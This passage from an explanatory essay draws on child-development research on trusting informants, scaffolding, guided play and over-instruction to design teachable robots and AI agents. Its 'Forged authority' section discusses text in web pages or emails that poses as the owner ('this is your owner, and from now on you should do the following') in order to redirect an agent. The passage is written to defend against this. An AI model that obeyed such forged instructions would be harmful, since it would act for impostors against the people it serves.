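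As the researchers expected, adults looked more at the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was. That exit got about 58% of the time they spent looking at either exit, compared with 38% when the bear didn't know. For toddlers the estimates were 56% and 66%, the reverse of the expected pattern. The researchers suggest that the toddlers may have watched the moving mouse and lost track of what the bear had seen, which fits the finding that adults looked back and forth between the two animals more often. They also suggest the opposite, that the toddlers may have understood the game so well that they expected the mouse to give the ignorant bear a hint.

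The experiment did not test false beliefs, so it does not settle that dispute. Most researchers still think children develop theory of mind in the preschool years. The experiment does show that a sample of 500 doesn't help if nobody knows how to interpret the measure. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, after a decade of ManyBabies studies, several of which gave null or reversed results.

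An engineer can take the order of the steps from this research without knowing how babies carry them out. To account for the father's ignorance, a robot with a camera can record which events happened while he was in the room and treat the rest as things he may not know. To account for his false beliefs, it also has to remember the last state of the room he saw and use that to interpret what he says.

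### Whom children trust

Children start judging informants long before they pass the test with Jill. Ishikawa and Itakura describe an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw faces turn towards a box where a cartoon animal was due to appear. One face was right every time and the other only one time in four, and the babies looked longer at the places the reliable face had indicated. In another study, 14- to 16-month-olds watched an adult look delighted at the contents of a container. They later followed that adult's gaze more often if there had really been a toy inside. Other babies had the same introduction and then saw the adult turn on a light with her forehead. They were more likely to copy her method if she had been reliable and to use their hands if she hadn't.

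These results come mostly from measuring where babies look and whom they copy, so they call for some of the same caution as the false-belief studies. The evidence from older children is stronger. A meta-analysis of 63 papers with 6,525 participants found that children between two and five choose whom to learn words from, although how well they choose depends on their age and the task. Children also give more weight to how accurate an informant has been than to how long they have known the informant.

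Three- and four-year-olds seem to judge a person's accuracy differently. In a 2007 study by Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris, two people named familiar objects, such as a ball, with different accuracy, and then gave conflicting names for an object the child had never seen. When one of them had made no mistakes, both age groups preferred the name that person gave. When one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the four-year-olds still preferred the more accurate person's answer, but the three-year-olds did not. The three-year-olds may have distrusted anyone who made even one mistake.

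A tutor can also mislead by saying something true but incomplete. In a 2014 study by Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz, six- and seven-year-olds saw a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. They rated the teacher lower if they knew that the toy had other functions. In a second experiment, six-year-olds explored a new toy more widely if its teacher had previously left something out. Younger children often take a lesson as complete. Bonawitz and colleagues found in 2011 that preschoolers who had been taught one function of a toy explored it less, and discovered less, than children who saw an adult set off the same function by accident.

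### Keeping score of a tutor

A robot can do what the four-year-olds did by counting. Suppose it begins as if it had already seen an average tutor give four right answers and one wrong one. Its estimate of the tutor's reliability r is then:

r = (4 + right answers) / (5 + all answers)

Before any advice, the estimate is 0.8. After three right answers it is 7/8, or 0.88, and after three wrong ones it is 4/8, or 0.5. If the robot started with forty imaginary right answers and ten wrong ones, the initial estimate would be the same, but three wrong answers would lower it only to 0.75. The larger the starting numbers the designer chooses, the less each new answer changes the estimate.

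The estimate then tells the robot how to weigh advice against its own experience. Suppose that one of two blocks fits a gap, and the robot's own trials make it 70% sure that it is the blue one. The father says "red". If his reliability is 0.8, the odds in favour of red are:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.7

This gives red a probability of 0.63, so the robot should try red. If the tutor's reliability were 0.6, the probability would be 0.39, and the robot should stay with blue. With two options, the robot should follow the tutor when the tutor's reliability is higher than the robot's confidence in its own answer. Even a poor tutor is therefore worth listening to when the robot has no idea which option is right. Ishikawa and Itakura report something similar in 18-month-olds, who were more willing to learn from an unreliable person when the situation was uncertain.

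The count has practical weaknesses. To update it, the robot has to find out whether the advice was right. If it rejects the father's advice and never tries red, it can't learn that he was right. If it counts every disagreement as his error, it will come to trust only people who agree with it. It also needs a separate count for each subject, since the father may give excellent advice about pyramids and useless advice about ovens.

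Nor does counting errors catch omissions. A tutor who shows one function of every toy and never mentions the others keeps a perfect score. The robot needs a second estimate, of how often the tutor tells it everything relevant. Suppose that half of all toys have more than one function, and that the father mentions the extra ones 90% of the time. If he shows only one, the chance that there are more is:

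(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The robot might reasonably stop exploring. But once it has learned that the tutor mentions the extras only half the time, the same demonstration leaves a 0.33 chance that there are extras, so it is worth pressing the other buttons.

### Advice and experience in one calculation

Real advice is usually more complex than a choice between red and blue. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent that combines messages in ordinary English, such as "avoid yellow at all cost", with what it sees for itself. They tested it on ten simple video games in which the player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover what the colours do and how to win.

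The agent considers possible rulebooks for the game, each written as a small program, and judges them by Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a rulebook, E is the agent's experience and L is the message. P(T) favours rulebooks with fewer rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent runs the rulebook as a game, repeats its own moves 20 times and counts how often the same events occur. For P(L | T), it gives the rulebook to a language model, asks for advice to a future player and uses the model's probability of writing the exact message received. For example, "Avoid yellow" is more probable under a rulebook in which yellow kills the player.

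With only five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible rulebooks, so the agent keeps 20 at a time, drops the poor ones and changes the others one rule at a time. The language model also suggests changes that fit the message. The agent plans with the best rulebook it has and explores where the 20 differ.

Colas and colleagues compared the agent with 120 people, who each played five games. A third received no advice, a third received a message from an earlier human player, and a third received one written by the agent. A message from a person cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. In four of the games, players who had read warnings about dangers died between 37% and 67% less often. Advice helped least when the challenge was to react quickly.

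The agent's own messages also helped people, slightly more than human messages did, though the difference was not significant. The agent learned clearly better from messages like its own than from human ones. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which another person can use but the agent mostly can't.

A standard deep reinforcement learner completed no levels within ten lives, and a language model playing alone never completed more than one per game. The second comparison is dated because the model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and current agents are far stronger. The study's agent also had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the vocabulary in which the games' rules were written, and no such list exists for a household.

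About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message said that harmless green blocks were dangerous. The person and the agent who received it both avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times.

The formula helps to explain why the agent behaved this way. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believes rulebook T would write the message. The agent uses it as if the adviser's beliefs were correct, and the formula has no term for a mistaken adviser. One harmless touch would count heavily against "green kills" and could correct the error, but the agent avoids green, so it never gets that evidence. And if all 20 rulebooks include the warning, they don't disagree about green, so the agent has no reason to investigate.

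Adding the reliability estimate r would soften this:

P(L | T) = r × P(L | adviser believes T) + (1 − r) × P(L | adviser is mistaken)

Suppose the agent starts by giving "green kills" a probability of 0.1. An informed adviser would write the warning 20% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. A mistaken adviser would write it 5% of the time either way. With full trust, the warning raises the probability to 0.69. With r at 0.9 it rises to 0.59, and with r at 0.5 only to 0.32. At 0.32, most of the 20 rulebooks would still treat green as harmless, but they would disagree enough to make green worth testing. A designer might also have the agent test a warning once when it has lives to spare. A kitchen robot has no spare lives, so obeying "don't touch the stove" is the better policy.

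Colas and colleagues say that such models will need to judge how reliable advice is, and suggest using several advisers. Their last experiment shows the risk of relying on only one. Ten agents played in turn, with two lives each, and each left a message for the next. Performance rose over the generations in most games. But in one game that could be won by two strategies, an accurate message could still describe only one of them. This sometimes steered later players away from the other strategy, so scores occasionally fell.

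### Language models as tutors

A teachable agent's tutor may itself be a language model, in which case we need to ask what the model knows about the learner. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a teaching task first used with people. A learner moves down a network of circles, each worth some points, but knows only some of the links between them. The tutor sees the whole network and the path the learner took, and can reveal one link to the learner.

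In an example from the instructions, the learner visits circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The circle before the last also has a link to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that link would have used it, so the tutor can infer that this one doesn't. Revealing it raises the total to 6, whereas revealing a link to a circle worth 0 changes nothing. The ideal tutor makes this calculation for every link x:

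U(x) = Σ P(K | path) × [V(K + x) − V(K)]

K is a set of links the learner might know, P(K | path) is the probability of that set given the path, and V is the best score a learner with that knowledge could get. A lazier tutor ignores the learner and reveals the link whose two ends carry the most points.

Some people reason about the learner, while others use shortcuts and score lower. Most of the language models scored close to the ideal tutor, and the ideal tutor's formula predicted their choices better than the shortcuts did. Results for several models, including o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more mixed. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

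The researchers then tried a prompt that improves human teaching, which asks the tutor to mark three links that the learner probably doesn't know before choosing. People who practised this way taught better, and continued to do so after the extra step was removed. The language models marked sensible links, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Asking a machine tutor to list a pupil's gaps first may therefore produce a good list without improving the lesson.

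**What the fit shows.** A good fit means that the formula predicts which links a model reveals. It doesn't show that the model works out what the learner knows, because a different process can produce the same choices. In the example with the circles, the lazy rule also picks the link to the 3. Results from the networks where the two rules disagree are evidence against that shortcut, but a language model could have learned a much better one that goes from paths and points to good answers without representing the learner. Harootonian and colleagues make this point and propose harder tests, such as tests with learners who don't plan in the expected way.

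The learner in the task always takes the best path it knows, but a robot that is still exploring often takes a worse one on purpose. A machine tutor that uses a shortcut to judge what the robot knows may then conclude that it doesn't know the better path and teach it again. The robot should therefore start a separate count for a machine tutor, based on whether that tutor's help works for this robot.

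### Forged authority

All these estimates assume that the robot knows whose advice it is hearing. In a living room, it can recognise the father fairly well by his face and voice. But in text, anyone can imitate his style and write "this is your owner, and from now on you should do the following". An agent that reads web pages and emails will encounter such forgeries.

Pedagogical cues do little to protect the agent from forged lessons. Suppose 60% of the father's real lessons contain "remember this". Once forgers learn that the phrase works, they will put it in every message, and it will become slight evidence of forgery. Making the agent more sensitive to cues only makes the forger's job easier. Children have a similar weakness. Babies prefer to look at people who have spoken their native language, and toddlers imitate members of their own group more than outsiders. The agent is easier to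 fool, though, because a program can imitate a writing style in seconds, while a familiar accent takes years to acquire.

The agent should therefore base its trust on the source of a message, and identify that source by something the message's author can't simply type, such as the account or device it came from. Text in a document carries the authority of the document's author, who may be unknown, even if the father asked the agent to read it. He has vouched for the request but not for the document's contents. An unidentified source may still be right about a fact, and the agent can check the claim like any other, but it shouldn't give that source the father's score or his right to set rules.

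Knowing the source is not enough either, because someone may steal the father's password or earn trust in order to abuse it. A tutor who gives fifty pieces of good advice about blocks has a reliability of 54/55, or 0.98, by the count above, but may then tell the robot to switch off the smoke alarm. Before an action like that, the robot should ask the father in person, however good the tutor's record.

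## Fitting help to the learner's level and withdrawing it

A fully trustworthy tutor who knows the task perfectly can still teach badly by helping too much or too little. Suppose a father is helping his daughter build a pyramid of blocks. If he places every block himself, she learns little about building one. If he only says "keep trying", she may give up before she finds out why the pyramid falls. He has to judge what she can nearly do, help her just enough to do it, and then help less.

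### The pyramid study

Psychologists call this kind of temporary help scaffolding, a term that goes back to the 1976 study by Wood, Bruner and Ross. They worked with 30 children aged three, four and five, using a wooden toy of 21 blocks that Wood (1986) describes in detail in *Aspects of teaching and learning*. Four blocks of one size make a square level, the five levels stack from largest to smallest, and a single block goes on top. To make a level, the child joins two blocks with a peg and a hole, joins the other two, and then joins the pairs. Any peg fits any hole, so there are many ways to join the blocks incorrectly.

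One tutor taught all the children. According to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, she had to get the child interested and then "let the child pace the task for himself as far as possible". She tried words before she used her hands, and chose each move by whether the child had just succeeded or failed. An anonymous student summary on Coggle gives the results by age:

| Age | Joins the child made without help | Success after the tutor showed | Success after the tutor told |
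|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | over 75% | 80% | 57% |

The three-year-olds also rejected 11 of the tutor's suggestions, while the older children rejected almost none. Showing worked better than telling at every age, but the tutor chose when to do each and may have used them in different situations. A child also counted as succeeding if they managed the next step, whether or not they learned to build the pyramid.

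Wood, Bruner and Ross identified six functions of tutoring from these lessons. Recruitment gets the child interested in the task, direction maintenance keeps the child working towards its goal, and frustration control makes mistakes easier to bear. These three concern motivation, and they matter for a robot mainly when it has goals of its own. The other three concern the task itself. Reducing the degrees of freedom means simplifying the task, for instance by holding one finished pair of the pyramid's blocks while the child makes the second. The other two are marking critical features, such as a block that is too small, and demonstration.

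The children could recognise a correct construction before they could build one. Wood reports that three-year-olds who tried to copy a finished level usually took their attempt apart if it looked wrong, but almost never if it looked right. A robot needs the same ability if it is to benefit from this kind of help. If it can't tell a correct level from an incorrect one, it has to ask its tutor about every attempt instead of continuing to try on its own after a hint.

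### A rule that failed to replicate

Wood and other colleagues later turned the tutor's behaviour into a rule. They sorted help into five levels by how much control the tutor takes:

1. A general prompt, such as "Now you make something".
2. A specific instruction, such as "Get four big blocks".
3. Pointing to the blocks the child needs.
4. Preparing the blocks, for example by turning a pair so that the hole faces the peg.
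5. Demonstrating the step.

The tutor should give more help immediately after the learner fails, and less in the next instruction after the learner succeeds. Psychologists call teaching that follows this rule contingent. When mothers taught their four-year-olds to build a pyramid, the children of mothers who followed the rule more often could do more alone afterwards. This could mean the rule works, or that it is easier to follow with a child who learns quickly.

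In 1978 Wood and colleagues compared contingent teaching with three other methods, with eight children taught by each method. The contingent group did far better. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, gives the differences as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, which would mean that the groups' scores hardly overlapped. Effects that large are rare in education, and with groups of eight, a few unusually keen children can produce them.

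Nobody repeated the experiment directly for over forty years. Then a team led by Nienke Smit at Utrecht University rebuilt the toy and the procedure, tested 285 children, and published the result in 2025 as *What it takes to tutor*. Children who received contingent teaching did no better than those whose tutor only demonstrated, only gave verbal instructions, or swung between the least and the most help. According to Hendrick, the tutors followed the rule 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, so sloppier teaching probably doesn't explain the different result. The other three groups did about as well as in 1978. Only the original contingent group stood out, because those eight children had attempted the task much more often.

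The experiment shows that, for three-year-olds with this toy, the rule was no better than much simpler methods. Smit suspects that many of the children could not yet keep their attention on a task shared with an adult. If so, the rule may still help older learners. Hendrick concludes that a fixed script can't replace a tutor's judgement about when to help, but the experiment doesn't show this because it had no group whose tutors simply used their judgement.

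Even a tutor who accepts the rule has to decide how long to let a learner struggle. Wood once thought this decision was straightforward but later concluded that there is no general answer. Building a computer tutor made the problem obvious, because a programmer has to specify the delay in advance. Wood and a colleague avoided the decision by letting children ask for help. But children who know less are, on average, less likely to ask when they are stuck and less able to use the help they get. A robot may have the same problem if it relies on its own estimate of whether it needs help, because a beginner's estimates are poor.

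### What a learner can do with help

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky introduced the other idea in this area, the zone of proximal development. The zone describes the learner, unlike scaffolding, which is something a tutor does. Two children may both fail to build a level alone, but one succeeds after a hint and the other fails even after a demonstration. They would get the same score on a test they took alone. Vygotsky thought this capacity to benefit from instruction was central to intelligence.

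Hendrick explains that the early scaffolding work did not cite Vygotsky and that other researchers merged it with his ideas after his writings appeared in English in 1978. Keeping the two apart helps to interpret the failed replication, which counts against one way of adjusting help but doesn't refute Vygotsky's idea that learners have a range of tasks they can do only with help.

For an agent, the zone is something a designer can measure. Let p₀ be the agent's chance of doing a task alone and pₕ its chance with a certain kind of help. A task is in the zone when p₀ is low and pₕ is much higher. Suppose a robot's chances are as follows:

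| Task | Alone | With a hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put two blocks side by side | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Stack five blocks | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The stack of three is the task to teach, but a system that picks goals by learning progress, as MAGELLAN does, might not choose it. If the robot's success rate without help has stayed at 0.20 for a week, its learning progress is zero, the same as for a task it could not do even with help.

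### Guided play against instruction and free play

Guided play applies the same idea to a whole activity, with the child still in charge. *Can guidance during play enhance children’s learning and development in educational contexts?* reviews 39 studies with 3,893 children, most aged three to six, and pools results for twelve comparisons.

The table gives each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive g favours guided play. At a g of 0.24, the average child in guided play would score higher than about 59% of the other group, and at 0.63, higher than about 74%.

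| Outcome | Compared with | Children | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early maths skills | Instruction | 1,165 | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Shape knowledge | Instruction | 111 | 0.63 | 0.17 to 1.09 |
| Task switching | Instruction | 132 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.74 |
| Spatial and maths vocabulary | Free play | 137 | 0.93 | 0.10 to 1.75 |
| Spatial and maths vocabulary | Instruction | 1,214 | -0.17 | -1.09 to 0.75 |
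| Early literacy skills | Instruction | 233 | 0.28 | -0.22 to 0.79 |
| Expressive vocabulary | Instruction | 628 | 0.21 | -0.04 to 0.46 |
| Receptive vocabulary | Instruction | 1,564 | -0.06 | -0.16 to 0.04 |
| Behaviour regulation | Instruction | 1,413 | -0.03 | -0.13 to 0.08 |
| Inhibitory control | Instruction | 145 | -0.06 | -0.39 to 0.27 |
| Prosocial behaviour | Instruction | 38 | 1.25 | -1.51 to 4.01 |
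| Social competence | Instruction | 214 | 0.06 | -0.21 to 0.33 |

Guided play did reliably better in four comparisons. In the other eight, the interval includes zero. The intervals for receptive vocabulary (the words a child understands) and behaviour regulation are narrow, so any difference is probably small, but the interval for prosocial behaviour is so wide that the studies provide almost no evidence about whether there is a difference.

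The four positive results are also less certain than they appear. With twelve tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about .004, and only the early maths result meets that threshold. The reviewers rated 38 of the 39 studies at high risk of bias and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also counted ordinary classroom treatment as direct instruction, so some comparison groups may not have received a carefully designed lesson.

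This is weaker support for guided play than the larger meta-analysis of assisted discovery suggests. A designer can reasonably conclude that leaving the child in charge rarely seems to reduce learning much and may help with shapes and numbers. The evidence here against leaving the child without guidance is a single pooled comparison with 137 children.

A smaller experiment makes it less likely that guidance works simply by giving children more exposure. In *Enhanced word learning and neural synchrony during children's storytelling*, children learned words better with scaffolding than in a passive lesson, even though the instructor said each name fewer times (about 12 instead of 19) and the children spent less of the time looking at the picture cards (39% instead of 69%).

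### A procedure for helping an agent

The tutor, whether a person or a program, should start by estimating what the learner can do, counting attempts alone separately from attempts with help. Suppose a robot stacks three blocks in one of eight attempts alone and in six of eight attempts with a hint. If each count starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimated success rates are 2/10 alone and 7/10 with a hint. Pooling the attempts would give 8/18, or about 0.44, which is too high for attempts alone and too low for attempts with a hint.

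The tutor then chooses a task where help greatly improves the learner's performance. Wood adds that the learner must already be succeeding at a good part of the task, because someone who is unsure about everything can't tell what a correction refers to. Wood also advises following the learner when the order of the steps doesn't matter. If the father suggests the bottom level and the robot starts correctly on the second, he should help with the second.

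The tutor then gives the least help likely to be enough. Wood treats each piece of help as a hypothesis about how much the learner needs, and the contingent rule is one way to test these hypotheses. If the tutor raises the help one level after each failure and lowers it one level after each success, the increases and decreases must nearly balance over a long lesson, because there are only five levels. The learner will therefore fail about half the time until it can manage with the least help.

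That may be too often for a child, or for a robot that can break things. If the tutor reduces help only after two successes in a row, the success rate settles at about 0.71, where the probability of two successes in a row is one half (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Given the failed replication, a designer should also compare any such rule with demonstrating every time.

The tutor can withdraw help by moving down the levels or by handing over more of the task. *The SocialAI school*, which applies developmental psychology to artificial agents, describes the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea of a format, a stable pattern of interaction such as peek-a-boo. The adult can hide a toy under a cloth or a face behind hands, but whatever is hidden always comes back. Once the child knows the pattern, they can take over parts of it. Similarly, the father could build all but the last level and let the robot finish, then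 leave it the last two levels on a later attempt.

Finally, the tutor has to test the learner without help. One success is not enough, since a robot that succeeds only half the time would pass a single test 50% of the time. It would pass three in a row 12.5% of the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time. The blocks should also start in new positions, or the robot may only have memorised a movement.

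### Help Me Explore

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes a tutor that does part of this for GANGSTR, the simulated robot arm from the checklist. GANGSTR works with five blocks. For each of the ten possible pairs, it perceives whether the blocks are close together and whether either is above the other. That makes 30 yes-or-no facts and about a billion combinations, of which roughly 70,000 are physically possible. Every attempt starts with the blocks unstacked, and the agent tries to learn to produce any possible arrangement.

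As it plays, GANGSTR maps the block arrangements it has come across. Each link between two arrangements records its success rate at getting from one to the other by moving a single block. It estimates the chance of completing a longer route by multiplying the success rates along it. Two steps with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45, while a detour of three steps at 0.9 each gives 0.73, so the detour is more likely to succeed. GANGSTR uses these routes to break a difficult goal into easier ones.

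The tutor has a complete map of the possible arrangements and a list of those the agent has discovered. By comparing the two, it can find a discovered arrangement that is one move away from an undiscovered one. It proposes goals in this way:

1. It asks for the discovered arrangement, called the frontier goal, such as a stack of three.
2. If the agent succeeds, it asks for the undiscovered one, called the beyond goal, such as a stack of four.
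3. If the agent fails at the beyond goal, it stores the pair in memory.

The tutor never demonstrates anything or touches the blocks. In the remaining episodes, the agent chooses its own goals. Half the time it picks any arrangement it has discovered, and half the time it takes a stored pair of goals and tries both again, as if the tutor were there.

Akakzia and colleagues tested each version on 264 goals from 11 classes, including stacks, pyramids and combinations of the two.

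| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No tutor | Failed to master tall stacks and complex combinations |
| Tutor in 0.1% of episodes | Clearly better than no tutor |
| Tutor in 0.2% | Mastered all 11 classes |
| Tutor in 5% or 20% | Learned faster than with a tutor in every episode |
| Tutor in 0.2%, no stored pairs | Struggled |
| Tutor in 20%, no stored pairs | Mastered the goals, but more slowly |
| Tutor in 0.2%, no breaking goals into steps | More than 45% worse than with steps |
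| No tutor, goals chosen by learning progress | Better than no tutor, worse than a tutor in 0.2% |
| No tutor, goals chosen by uncertainty | About the same as no tutor |

The two automatic curricula chose only among arrangements the agent had already discovered. GANGSTR never found stacks of four or five by itself, so neither curriculum could select them for practice. The learning-progress version even had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the same 11 classes they used in the test. A curriculum that can invent goals might do better. IMAGINE, for example, can combine words it has learned into new goals. The experiment therefore shows that a tutor beats these two curricula, but it doesn't establish Akakzia and colleagues' broader conclusion that automatic methods can't replace a tutor.

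The tutor helped even with goals the agent could find alone. GANGSTR came across two separate stacks of two by accident but didn't learn to build them reliably until the tutor began proposing them. The tutor asked for the frontier goal first, which left the agent one move away from the harder goal. This is one way to reduce the degrees of freedom, since the agent has to solve only the last step.

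These results support mixing tutoring with independent practice. The tutor leads the agent to arrangements it would not have reached alone, and practice makes the agent reliable at reaching them. The agent that followed the tutor in every episode had no time to practice alone, which probably explains why it learned more slowly. In the 20% version, the tutor also became unnecessary. It ran out of new arrangements to propose after about 30% of the training, and the agent continued alone.

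It is much less clear how far this applies to human tutors. Akakzia and colleagues trained each version only five times, from different random starting points, in one simulated environment. That is enough to detect the large gap between some tutoring and none, but gives only a rough idea of the best proportion. Their tutor also knew every possible arrangement and exactly which ones the agent had found, and it communicated goals in the agent's own code. A father knows none of this precisely, so he might propose a stack the robot mastered last week, or one that it can't yet reach from anything it knows.

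The 0.2% also depends on the learner. When GANGSTR could not break goals into steps, it fell far behind with the same amount of tutoring. Even a small share of a long training run in simulation may be more proposals than a person would want to make.

### Private speech and rehearsal

Children also keep using a tutor's guidance after the tutor has gone. In Vygotsky's theory, as Sigaud and colleagues summarise it, children gradually learn to give themselves the guidance they first received from someone else. Parents describe what a child is doing, direct the child's attention and split up tasks. Children then start to guide themselves by talking aloud, which psychologists call private speech, and later do it silently. The daughter might mutter "big one at the bottom" as she reaches into the box. Many studies link private speech to planning and problem solving, and children use it more when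 a task gets harder.

GANGSTR's stored pairs are a simple version of this internalisation. Removing them, so that the agent could not rehearse, mattered most when the tutor was rarely there. With a tutor in 0.2% of episodes, the agent without rehearsal did not reach the level of the one with it. With a tutor in 20% of episodes, rehearsal only made learning faster, presumably because the tutor would soon propose the same kind of goal again. Rehearsal is therefore worth building into a household robot whose owner has little time to teach.

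However, GANGSTR stores something closer to a to-do list than to private speech. It keeps the goals the tutor proposed but doesn't learn how the tutor chose them, so it couldn't work out its own intermediate goals for a new set of objects. A child who has learned to ask "which one is biggest?" can use that question with any set of blocks.

This is a reason for a tutor to choose the kind of help carefully, as well as the amount. Wood warns that a learner who solves a problem using cues specific to the situation may not be able to solve the next one. When the father points at a block, he solves the immediate problem, but the robot can't point for itself later. If he says "find the next biggest", the robot can repeat that instruction when he is gone. This difference is lost in the five levels, where pointing is just one step more help than a specific instruction.

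### When success disappears with the tutor

Suppose a father is teaching a robot to pick the biggest of five blocks, and he always points at it. The robot can pick the right block every time by looking for the biggest one or by following his finger, and a reward for the right block strengthens both habits equally. If the robot has learned to follow his finger, its success drops from 100% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing, when he leaves the room. A drop like that is the clearest sign of too much help, but he can't see it until he stops helping.

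A tutor can keep a robot from relying on his pointing by not pointing in some trials. Suppose he doesn't point in one trial out of five, and a robot that relies on his finger then has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. That robot is right in 84% of trials (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that looks for the biggest block is right in all of them. If he doesn't point in half the trials, the robot that relies on his finger is right in only 60%, so it has more to gain from learning the real rule. Help Me Explore avoids this problem because its tutor proposes only goals, and the agent has to find the movements itself.

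Training a language model with hints raises the same difficulty. To teach a model mathematics, developers often have it try each problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If a hint raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the chance of at least one success rises to 94%.

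Guide, a training method that researchers at Scale AI described in 2025, gives the model a hint only when all its attempts at a problem have failed. It then adjusts the training to make the model more likely to produce the successful reasoning without the hint. Scaf-GRPO, also from 2025, waits until the model has stopped improving alone and then gives hints that go from a general idea to a concrete step, much like the five levels of help for the pyramid. In the reported test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Scaf-GRPO scored 44% higher, in relative terms, than one trained the same way without hints. However, the test was a competition exam with 30 problems, so a few more correct answers make a large relative difference.

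Giving hints only when every attempt fails also means that the hints stop automatically as the model improves. Once the model can solve a problem alone in a quarter of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 90% of the time, so the model rarely gets a hint. The hint must still leave the model some work to do. If it gives away the answer, all eight attempts succeed, their scores are equal again, and the model learns as little as when all eight failed.

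## Combining the tutor's goals with the agent's own

A robot might be practising how to balance a block on its corner when the father asks it to build a pyramid. An autotelic robot then has to drop its own goal, finish it first or refuse, and its designer has to choose the rule it follows. A robot that only waits for tasks doesn't face this conflict because it has no goal of its own to interrupt.

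### Motivating an agent

Children, too, are often busy with something else. Sigaud and colleagues interpret most of the tutoring in the 1976 pyramid lessons as motivational: winning the child's interest, keeping the child on the task and limiting frustration. The children had played freely with the blocks before the tutor stepped in. Sigaud and colleagues cite another experiment in which children explored a toy before an adult showed them anything. Those children developed interests of their own, which a tutor could then guide.

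All three jobs are useful even if the robot has no feelings. To win its interest, the father has to make it more likely to choose the pyramid. He can ask for one, if the robot is designed to give requests some weight, or he can put the right blocks within its reach. Sigaud and colleagues credit GANGSTR with responding to this kind of motivation, but a tutor doesn't need to win the interest of an agent that always does what the tutor proposes.

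A robot that picks a new goal after every attempt may abandon the pyramid after one failure. To keep it on the task, the designer can make it stay with a goal for, say, ten attempts, and restart the count when the father reminds it of the goal.

Limiting frustration can help a robot too, although it sounds like the kind of help that depends most on feelings. A robot that keeps failing at the pyramid records no learning progress, so it moves on to another goal. If the father helps it succeed some of the time, it records some progress and is more likely to continue. The same help works for a child, who might otherwise give up because failing is unpleasant.

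### When a lesson ends the exploring

Tutors can also damage the motivation they are trying to use. One example is the toy experiment mentioned earlier, which Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) reported in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*. It involved 85 children in four groups and a toy with several hidden functions. Glessmer (2015), in *Can there be “too much” instruction?*, describes the lesson one group received. The experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked, demonstrated one function and said, "Wow, see that? This is how my toy works!" With a second group, she broke off straight after the demonstration, as if she had remembered something she had to do. A third group saw her set off the function apparently by accident, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

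Children who had the full lesson played for less time, tried fewer actions and found fewer of the other functions than the rest. Children whose lesson was interrupted had seen the same demonstration, so the demonstration alone cannot explain the difference between these two groups. They could suppose that the adult had more to show, while those who had the full lesson had reason to think she had finished.

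Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tried to separate the demonstration from the announcement. They used a box that squeaked, lit up, raised a ladybird in a tube and showed a turtle through a periscope. The experimenter demonstrated one of these functions to half of 128 children aged four to six. The other half explored the box until they found a function, and then she took the box away. She told half the children in each group, "This is how this toy can be played with!" The rest heard either an excuse for leaving or just "Super". All 128 then played with the box alone, as did another 20 children who had received no lesson.

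| First function | What the adult said about it | Share of playtime spent on it | Different actions tried | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult showed it | "This is how…" | 52% | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| Child found it | "This is how…" | 53% | 5.8 | 1.09 |
| Adult showed it | Nothing | 29% | 6.2 | 1.34 |
| Child found it | "Super" | 43% | 6.1 | 1.03 |

Children who heard the announcement spent more of their time on the first function, whoever had found it. But the group that had both the announcement and the demonstration tried fewer actions than the other groups (p = .006). Total playtime was about five minutes in every group.

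The result for the number of functions found, which matters most, is less clear. The same planned comparison gave p = .044, above the .025 threshold required after correcting for two tests. Children who had the full lesson did find fewer functions than the 20 who had none (p = .010). The researchers also replaced ten children who could not or would not find a function by themselves, so the groups that explored first may contain keener explorers. When the researchers pooled the groups, the announcement was associated with fewer actions overall (5.1 compared with 6.1). Letting a child find something before the adult comments on it probably does less harm than showing it to the child, but it may still do some.

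A tutor can also say how complete a lesson is. Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017) argue in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* that human teachers signal, through how they teach and the remarks they add, whether a pupil should copy closely or is free to change things. One such remark would be "This is one thing it does."

### What rewards do to later interest

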